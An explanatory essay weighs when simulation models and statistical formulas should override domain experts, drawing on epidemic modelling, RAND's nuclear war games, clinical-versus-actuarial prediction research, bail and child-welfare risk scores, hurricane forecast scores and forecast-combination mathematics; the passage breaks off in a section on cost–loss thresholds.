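# When a simulation should overrule expert judgement in high-stakes decisions

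## What does it mean for a simulation to overrule an expert?

A simulation model is a set of assumptions about how a system works, which people run on a computer or build at small scale to work out what would happen under given conditions. Engineers model bridges, weather services model the atmosphere, and health ministries model epidemics. A domain expert is someone with long practical experience of the system, such as a vet, fisher, structural engineer or forecaster. People facing a hard decision often consult both, and the two usually roughly agree. Sometimes, however, the simulation supports one course of action while experts recommend another, and the decision has to be made before events show which was right.

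A simulation overrules an expert when a person with authority acts on the simulation's result, and the expert's advice alone would have led them to a different decision. An expert can overrule a simulation in the same way. For example, a mayor overrides the town's doctors by closing the schools because of a forecast, against their advice, and overrides the model by keeping the schools open on their advice. If both sources would have led to the same choice, neither is overridden, however far apart their numbers are.

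### The parts of a simulation

Take a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a new illness. The simplest epidemic model sorts the inhabitants into three groups (susceptible, infected, recovered) and moves people between them once a day by two rules:

new infections = infection rate × infected × (susceptible ÷ population)

recoveries = recovery rate × infected

Suppose the infection rate is 0.4 a day, so one infected person surrounded by susceptible people would infect 0.4 of them daily. The recovery rate is 0.2, so a fifth of the infected recover each day and the illness lasts five days on average. If 100 people are ill and 99% of the population is susceptible, the first day brings 0.4 × 100 × 0.99 = 39.6 new infections and 20 recoveries, which leaves about 120 people ill. The results for the first three days, rounded to whole people, are shown below.

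| Day | New infections | Recoveries | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 9,860 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 47 | 24 | 9,813 | 143 | 44 |
| 3 | 56 | 29 | 9,757 | 170 | 72 |

The three groups and two rules are the model's structure, and the two rates are its parameters. The first row holds the starting conditions, and everything below it is output. A model of the climate or a car crash has the same kinds of parts, but far more of them.

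Some of these inputs are data. The population comes from a census, and the recovery rate comes from doctors who followed patients, though perhaps in another country. The figure of 100 infected combines data and judgement, since the clinic has found 50 cases and the modeller assumes it misses half. Early in an outbreak, the infection rate is mostly judgement, taken from another town that may or may not resemble this one. The model's structure is entirely judgement. Someone chose to assume that everybody mixes evenly, that the recovered stay immune, and that nobody changes their habits when the neighbours fall ill.

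The model's advice depends a good deal on the guessed infection rate. The model gives 132 infected on day three with a rate of 0.3, and 170 with a rate of 0.4. A clinic that misses half the cases could hardly tell these two epidemics apart. But the first peaks around day 34 with about 720 people ill at once, and the second around day 23 with about 1,660. If the hospital can cope with 1,000 people ill at once, the two guesses lead to opposite advice, even though both are defensible.

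Four terms for checking and adjusting models are easy to mix up. Verification is checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations. Validation is checking the model's outputs against the real system, for a stated use. Tuning, which engineers often call calibration, is adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs fit known data. Calibration, as forecasters use the word, is agreement between stated probabilities or rates and how often the events occur. Anyone can verify the table above with a pocket calculator, but doing so doesn't test whether the townspeople mix evenly.

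### Formulas, and three jobs for a model

A simulation models a mechanism, whereas a statistical prediction rule is a formula, fitted to past cases, that makes a forecast from a few measured facts. For the same town, an analyst might use the records of 200 earlier outbreaks to fit a formula that predicts the height of the peak from the first week's cases and the density of housing. The formula would contain no infection rate and no groups of people. It might well forecast better than the simulation, and such formulas have a long track record against professional judgement. But it can't be used to predict the effect of closing the schools unless enough of those 200 towns closed theirs. With the simulation, the modeller can lower the infection rate and run it again, though somebody has to guess how far to lower it.

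Organisations use models in three ways, and what counts as overruling an expert depends on which. The model has the least influence when it only informs the decision, as one source of information among several. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe work of this kind with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. For a heatwave in Pakistan, a reasonably confident forecast was possible several days ahead, early enough for the charities to act. For some other hazards and regions, Thompson and Smith expect the forecast to hold almost no information, and they advise excluding it and deciding on social, economic and practical grounds.

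When a model only advises, an official can ignore its output without leaving a record. A model can also set the default. The town might agree beforehand that the hospital opens an extra ward whenever the forecast peak exceeds 1,000, unless the chief physician gives written reasons for keeping it shut. This puts the burden of argument on the physician. Or the town can have the ward open automatically at that threshold. The physician's experience can then enter only earlier, when people choose the threshold and build the model, and any later disagreement between the physician and the forecast may go unnoticed.

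### Judgement on both sides

When a simulation overrules an expert, there is human judgement on both sides. A person chose the infection rate of 0.4, for example. Thompson and Smith argue that presenting a model's output at face value as a prediction is itself an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect, and that this judgement is often demonstrably false. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which took the range containing 90% of the model results for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. The experts who made that judgement had worked on the underlying models themselves. They were correcting for structural error, which remains whatever the parameter values because a model leaves out or misstates part of how the system works.

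Modellers also disagree among themselves. In a later essay for the LSE Business Review, Thompson notes that equally qualified experts can differ over the right assumptions, which leaves a decision-maker who is probably not an expert to choose between models. An apparent disagreement between a model and an expert may be between one expert's written assumptions and another's unwritten ones. A doctor who expects the outbreak to fade once the harvest takes people into the fields is also using a model, with a structure and a rough parameter that nobody has written down.

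Writing the assumptions down does have advantages. The same inputs give the same output every time. A critic can find the 0.4, ask where it came from and try another number. The computer can also work out consequences of those assumptions that people would miss by intuition alone. Few people would guess that raising the value from 0.3 to 0.4 more than doubles the peak.

The doctor knows that the largest employer sent its workers home on Tuesday, which no dataset records yet. She also has tacit knowledge, which people use reliably without being able to spell it out, and may sense from how her patients look that this illness is behaving differently from last year's. Most importantly, she can notice something the modeller never thought to include. Thompson and Smith call such an event a "Big Surprise" and note that nobody can even express its possibility within the model. The doctor's weakness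 is that others cannot easily inspect her reasoning, and she may not be able to say which parts of it are based on this town and which on towns she remembers.

### Simulated wars and combat experience

The dispute took its modern form in American nuclear planning in the 1950s and 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked chiefly for the US Air Force, had hired mathematicians, economists and social scientists to study a kind of war nobody had fought. Albert Wohlstetter, F.S. Hoffman and colleagues analysed which factors should determine the choice of bomber bases for 1956 to 1961. Others at RAND built war games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, the mathematician Alexander Mood argued in 1954 that war gaming could now solve problems once thought "answerable only by appeal to the judgment of experts".

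In the mathematicians' Cold War Game, a few players ran nineteen countries, each with a five-commodity economy, for two weeks. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply data, but not to apply their intuition when the model was used. A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack. A country that had not suffered such an attack the year before lost 50% of its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military strength in a first strike. No country had ever undergone such an attack, so the percentages had to be someone's estimates. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both.

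RAND's social scientists thought the design absurd. They believed the game still depended on the mathematicians' judgement, which was hidden in the choice of variables. They built a rival version in which players drew on their knowledge of each country's history and politics, and in that version nobody ever used a nuclear weapon. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel the seriousness of their actions. The surviving records are too sparse to prove this, and the mathematicians' players may have just been testing the limits of a board game. Still, two groups in one organisation simulated the same rivalry in the same years and got opposite results, which would have given an officer who distrusted simulated wars strong evidence for his view.

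Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, brought the method into the Pentagon in 1961, along with young civilian analysts whom the press called his Whiz Kids. The best known was Alain Enthoven, an economist who had spent four years at RAND. One officer complained to Time magazine, "These guys have never fired a shot in anger." Enthoven told the Naval War College that the question should be "what's right, not who's right". Time's *Defense*, the profile that quoted him, said that to the analysts, military "experience" often meant "emotion".

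Enthoven and the generals disagreed most sharply over the B-70, a bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. In an interview two decades later, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven explained the generals' reasoning with some sympathy. Fighter planes had always been the threat to bombers, so throughout the generals' careers the best bomber had been one that flew higher, faster and farther. RAND's studies were instead based on the threat of missiles destroying bombers on the runway, where speed is no help. The generals replied that a commander can launch bombers on warning and call them back if the alarm is false. Enthoven answered that bombers had to launch on warning because they were so exposed on the ground. This account comes from the side that won, but it shows that the dispute was between two models, RAND's and the generals', which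 was never written down.

The calculations seldom settled a question alone. The Air Force wanted about 2,400 Minuteman missiles. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Alain Enthoven, 1986* (1986), Enthoven recalled that his office plotted targets destroyed against missiles bought and found that the curve went nearly flat at around 1,000. White House advisers pointed out that it was also nearly flat between 800 and 1,000. Enthoven agreed that they had a point, but replied on political grounds that the Pentagon was already scrapping so many other weapons that it could reasonably cut only so far.

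The analysis of missile defence depended on one structural assumption about how the Soviet Union would respond. Enthoven's analysts found that a $40 billion system might save tens of millions of lives if the Soviets did nothing, but would achieve nothing if they spent some $5 billion on decoys and multiple warheads. The analysts expected them to respond. General Kenneth Nichols, who had worked on the system, later blamed its cancellation on civilians and their abstract numbers. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Nichols, 1986* (1986), he argued that Soviet planners would have had to take even a 60 to 80% effective defence into account, though neither he nor Enthoven could check who was right.

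Enthoven's best-known contribution to the argument is his supposed reply to an Air Force officer who doubted his advice on nuclear war planning: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, traces the quote to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, so the attribution depends on Kaplan's account. *Clown Prince of Nuclear War*, The American Conservative's review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's biography of Herman Kahn, quotes Kahn, another RAND strategist, asking officers a very similar question, "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?"

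The retort is a serious one, because applying experience to an event that nobody has lived through is also extrapolation. The officer who had flown over Germany in 1944 was extrapolating from what he knew to a different kind of war, much as the analyst was extrapolating from his equations, and the officer's confidence came from the conditions he had experienced. But this only puts the two on an equal footing. It gives no reason to trust the simulation more, since nobody could validate it against a nuclear war either. Kahn said that "everybody is a theorist" in this field, which acknowledges the same limit.

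Michaels objects that the retort succeeds by framing the question too narrowly. There have been no nuclear wars, but nuclear states have been involved in many wars and crises, from the Berlin blockade to Ukraine, and no government has decided to use the weapons since 1945. People who know those crises know something about how leaders reach or avoid that decision. Scenarios of nuclear war generally leave the decision out because they begin after someone has made it. Enthoven had made a similar distinction himself. He told Time that intuition and experience alone will not reveal how many missiles it takes to destroy a set of targets, and that no calculation will give the reliability of an ally or the political consequences of a military operation.

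## What does the record of formulas and forecasts against experts show?

Nobody could check whether the generals' predictions or RAND's were more accurate, because the war they were arguing about never happened. Psychologists, doctors and weather forecasters, by contrast, make the same kind of prediction thousands of times and later learn how many came true, so researchers can count who was right more often.

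In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and a statistical formula had forecast the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did roughly as well as the professionals or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. Experts with long experience did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

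### Consistency and the broken leg

A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, but people don't. Suppose a formula's estimates of patients' risk typically miss by 15 percentage points. A doctor weighs the facts as the formula does on average, but her estimate for any one patient typically varies by 10 points, depending on how tired she is and whom she saw last. Independent errors combine as squares, so she typically misses by √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. Her typical error is a fifth larger than the formula's, entirely because she is inconsistent.

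Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) showed that a formula imitating an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Using a personality questionnaire, 29 clinicians had judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Most of the formulas then diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's habits of judgement consistently.

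Meehl also described the case in which an expert should overrule a formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often. A broken leg is decisive and anyone can check it with an X-ray, whereas most of the reasons people give for departing from a formula are neither decisive nor easy to check.

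### Doctors do better than the general record suggests

Reviews of ordinary medical practice give little support to the stronger claim that there are no known cases of clinicians reliably beating statistical methods, which often appears in accounts of this research, such as the online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which doctors and a diagnostic rule had assessed the same patients, for conditions from blood clots in the lung to broken ankles. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and rules wrongly cleared a similar share of patients, and in nine of those 36 the rule also spared more people further tests. The rules missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in two, and in those two they raised more false alarms.

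Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors and rules came from where each drew the line between sick and well. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients by Kline and colleagues, doctors caught 71% of lung clots and cleared 67% of patients. A rule called PERC caught 96% of clots but cleared only 24% of patients. A doctor told to clear only the safest patients would also miss fewer clots. When Kabrhel and colleagues compared doctors with another rule, the Wells score, in 7,940 patients, both cleared almost equal shares of patients, and the doctors caught 69% of clots while the rule caught 68%.

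Researchers who study prognosis usually avoid the problem of thresholds by reporting the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Say a doctor gives risks of 60% and 20% to two patients who later die, and 50%, 15% and 10% to three who survive. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the doctor ranked five correctly, so her AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

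Doctors and formulas are nearly level at prognosis when measured by AUC. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies and found a median AUC of 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, while the models did better in 31 and the clinicians did better in 35.

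But the AUC measures only ranking, not calibration. If the doctor in the example halved all five of her estimates, her AUC would still be 0.83, although her patients would now seem half as likely to die. In the four studies that compared calibration, the models did better. Calibration matters a lot when a decision depends on a threshold, as when a hospital operates only if the risk of death without surgery exceeds 10%.

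The evidence is weak on both questions. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 studies as having a high risk of bias. In the diagnostic studies, researchers who applied a rule afterwards may already have known who was ill, which would favour the rule. But in most of those comparisons, doctors recorded the patient's details on a structured form before judging, which may have made them more consistent than usual. The doctors had also generally examined the patient, so they had a chance to notice important facts that the rule left out.

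### What happens when people can override a formula

These reviews mostly compare the doctor's judgement with the formula's. In practice, an official often sees the formula's output before deciding, and the hope is that she will follow it unless she knows something it leaves out.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could override a formula's recommendations. The judges decided which defendants to release before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. For each defendant, they received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges went against the recommendation 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the formula marked for release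 and released 54% of those it marked for detention.

Scoring these overrides is hard because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues worked around this by using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers extrapolated from them to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below that score. They then compared each judge with the formula at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone wouldn't make a judge look inaccurate.

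The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the formula, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

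The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events, becoming harsher towards unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points over the next couple of work periods. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best tenth, which makes it hard to leave discretion only to them.

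The judges were overriding a formula that worked, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had one that was partly faulty. The staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 a computer showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong data into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and looked at how the staff had handled them.

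The staff had caught many of the errors. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the investigated families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band. The highest scores carried a flag that required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop the case. Staff investigated 66% of flagged families overall, but only 57% of those with a mistaken flag.

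They could do this partly because they could still see the records from which the computer drew its data, and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The study mainly measured decisions against the corrected score, so it shows that people can notice when a formula has gone wrong. It doesn't show that they would beat a formula that was working properly, which the bail judges mostly failed to do. An organisation that lets its staff override a formula may therefore lose some accuracy when the formula works, in return for protection when it goes badly wrong.

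Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of combining a person with an AI depends on which is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, on a scale where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where the person was better.

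In one of these experiments, for example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drew on 420 papers and used AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding is exploratory.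 AI systems have changed a great deal since the earlier experiments, but when the AI is the stronger of the two, giving a person the final say still tends to make the results worse.

### Hurricane forecasts

Most of this evidence concerns formulas and classifiers. The best record for simulations comes from weather forecasting. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's track (the position of its centre) and intensity (the strength of its winds) up to five days ahead. Its staff score every forecast after the season.

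The forecasters consult two kinds of model. Physical models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern moving air and heat. Google DeepMind's model learned from large sets of past weather data, so it is closer to a statistical prediction rule than to a simulation. The forecasters see recent runs of the models before they issue a forecast, so the scores compare experts who use models against models alone.

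The table gives average errors for 2025 from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). For each lead time, it shows the physical model that turned out best. No forecaster could have known in advance which model that would be, so the comparison is biased in the models' favour.

| Basin and lead time | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Track: best physical | Intensity: official | Intensity: DeepMind | Intensity: best physical |
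|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 100.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
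| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 51.4 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 4 days | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |

*Track errors in nautical miles, intensity errors in knots.*

The forecasters predicted storm tracks better than every physical model at every lead time in both oceans. Experts who had the simulations did better than any single simulation, whereas most of the bail judges who had a formula did worse than the formula alone. DeepMind's model then beat the forecasters at some lead times. In the Atlantic it was about 18% ahead at three days but no longer ahead by day five. In the eastern Pacific it was level on the first day and 27% ahead on the fourth. Its advantage came at short range in one ocean and long range in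 the other, which suggests that one season can prove little. The five-day scores rest on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart.

The forecasters predicted intensity about as accurately as DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and more accurately in the eastern Pacific, although physical models built for hurricanes did better there in forecasts four and five days out. Over the three seasons to 2025 the forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day.

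The gap between DeepMind's model and the official forecast of storm tracks has widened in the 2026 season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports combined scores for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days and was about level with it on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from a blend of several models that corrects each for its past biases. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic was quiet that year and the Pacific busy, so the combined scores probably give more weight to the Pacific, where DeepMind's model already had a long-range lead.

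People planning an evacuation need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts jumped from run to run while the official ones moved steadily east. Local 10 notes that the forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

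A model that predicts one quantity well may still predict another badly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than the centre's physical model in 2025 but showed basically no skill on intensity. An official who trusted the AI model's wind speeds because its track forecasts were good would have made a serious mistake. On the scores so far, a forecaster needs a good reason to depart from DeepMind's track several days out, but a much weaker one to depart from its wind speeds.

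### When to trust intuition, and when to trust a model

Hurricane forecasters improve on their simulations, but most bail judges make their formula worse. One explanation comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders making good decisions in seconds. They set out to find where they disagreed about expertise and ended up largely agreeing. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had long practice, with prompt, clear feedback, in which to learn them. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition deserves trust.

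Forecasters meet both conditions, because the atmosphere obeys stable laws and they can compare every forecast with the storm within five days. A bail judge gets far worse feedback, since a wrongly detained defendant can never show that the detention was a mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who was known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between and so gave them the disease he had predicted, which meant that prompt, consistent feedback misled him about his skill.

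An expert facing a one-off decision, such as whether to approve a new kind of dam, has had no practice or feedback on similar decisions. But a model of the dam is also untested. Meehl's formulas got their weights from past cases with known outcomes, and hundreds of forecasts from the hurricane models are scored each season. The engineer who simulates the dam has no such record. If the model leaves out something important about the rock beneath the dam, nobody may discover this until the reservoir is full. Grove and colleagues found a 10% average advantage for formulas in predictions made repeatedly under similar conditions, and that advantage can't be assumed for a simulation just because it also uses arithmetic.

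Part of the record carries over to one-off decisions, because people weigh the same facts inconsistently in those too, and a written model is still more consistent. Many one-off decisions also contain parts that recur. A mayor may never have had to evacuate her city before, but forecasters have predicted the tracks of hundreds of hurricanes, so she has good reason to prefer the model with the best forecasting record to a local captain's sense of where this hurricane is heading. If another simulation predicts that 80% of residents will leave when told to, she should ask how many real evacuations it has been checked against. If there are none, she has no more reason to trust that figure than the estimate of a police chief who knows the neighbourhoods.

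## How much weight should a model get beside an expert?

Suppose a mayor has two forecasts of how high the water in the harbour will rise in a coming storm. A model predicts a peak of 300 centimetres, and the harbour captain expects 360. In past storms the model has typically missed by 10 centimetres and the captain by 20, and neither has tended to guess too high or too low. Although the model is more accurate, the mayor can usually do better by combining the two forecasts than by using the model's alone.

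### Combining two estimates

If the mayor gives the model a weight of w, and the captain the rest, her estimate is

w × 300 + (1 − w) × 360

Write s_m and s_e for the typical errors of the model and the expert (strictly, their standard deviations), and r for the correlation between those errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average squared error of the combined estimate is then

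w²·s_m² + (1 − w)²·s_e² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_e

Plotted against w, this makes a U-shaped curve. The best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

w = (s_e² − r·s_m·s_e) / (s_m² + s_e² − 2r·s_m·s_e)

J.M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight one forecast against another in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Most forecasters see it as one of the studies that started the field, according to Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1990).

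If the two errors are unrelated, the model's weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined estimate is 312 centimetres, with a typical error of 8.9 centimetres, compared with 10 for the model alone. The captain's errors are twice as large as the model's, but his estimate still gets a fifth of the weight because their errors have different causes and partly cancel.

The captain's opinion should get less weight as his errors become more correlated with the model's. At a correlation of 0.25, the model's weight is 0.875. At 0.5, it is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or exactly 1, so the captain's opinion gets no weight. In general, the model should get all the weight once the correlation r reaches s_m/s_e. This would happen if the captain took the model's forecast and shifted it by guesswork, because his error would then be the model's error plus noise, which can't help correct the forecast.

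Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that at still higher correlations the formula gives the model a weight above 1 and the captain a negative weight. If r were 0.7, the mayor would lower her estimate to 289 centimetres because the captain expects a higher flood. This is logical, since he would be exaggerating an error that the model shares, but few people know r well enough to use a negative weight, so in practice the mayor should ignore him.

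Suppose the harbour wall is 330 centimetres high. The mayor would evacuate the seafront on the captain's figure alone. The combined estimate of 312 centimetres is 18 centimetres below the top of the wall, but if the errors follow a bell curve, it still leaves a 2.2% chance that water comes over. The model alone gives 0.13%. Leaving the captain out lowers the expected peak by only 12 centimetres, but it makes a flood look about sixteen times less likely.

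The formula needs a good record of past errors. With a short record, its weights can give a less accurate result than a plain average, because errors in estimating the weights can lose more accuracy than the weights gain, as Claeskens and colleagues show. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that a plain average is hard to beat. One such average came third for yearly data in a large forecasting competition, against far more elaborate methods. For two sources with unrelated errors, a plain average is more accurate than the better source alone as long as the worse source's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. The captain's typical error is twice the model's, so the mayor would do better with the model alone than with a plain average.

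Extra sources add little if they share data or assumptions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. If ten models are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average is about as good as the average of 1.8 such models with independent errors, and adding more models can never raise that figure above two. The same problem arises with ten engineers who trained under one professor. Hurricane forecasters' errors must correlate with those of the models they consult, but the forecasters must also add something of their own, because they have predicted storm tracks more accurately than every physical model.

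### The chance that the model is wrong

A record of past errors can't reveal a flaw that has not yet mattered. This is most serious when a model gives a very low probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster on the condition that the reasoning behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and reading the upright bar as "given that the reasoning is", the full probability is

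P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possible flaw. If the modellers refined their calculation and got one in ten million, the total would only fall to about ten in a million.

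Ord and colleagues gathered evidence on how often careful work contains mistakes. One estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most came from rounding or copying. Physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb. This evidence makes a 1% error rate look reasonable for a long calculation that nobody has tested against reality, though it doesn't establish the rate for any particular simulation.

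Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Nobody can be that sure of the physics, so practically all of the remaining risk comes from a possible flaw in the safety argument. An earlier accelerator, on Long Island, had run for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected a gap in its safety argument.

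A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two calculations both give one in a million, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings built their safety case for the collider this way. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars showed that they must grow too slowly to be dangerous.

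If a model gives a risk of one in a million, the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher, so any doubt about the model raises the estimate. With a moderate figure such as 2%, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, and a 1% chance that the model is flawed hardly changes the estimate.

The hardest number to supply is the probability of disaster if the model is flawed. When a model and an expert disagree, the decision-maker can use the expert's estimate, because she would have relied on the expert if there were no model. The formula then becomes a weighted average of the model's probability and the expert's, in which the model's weight is the chance that it is sound.

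### Warnings and reassurances

Whether a probability justifies action depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Going without the precaution costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worthwhile if p is greater than C/L.

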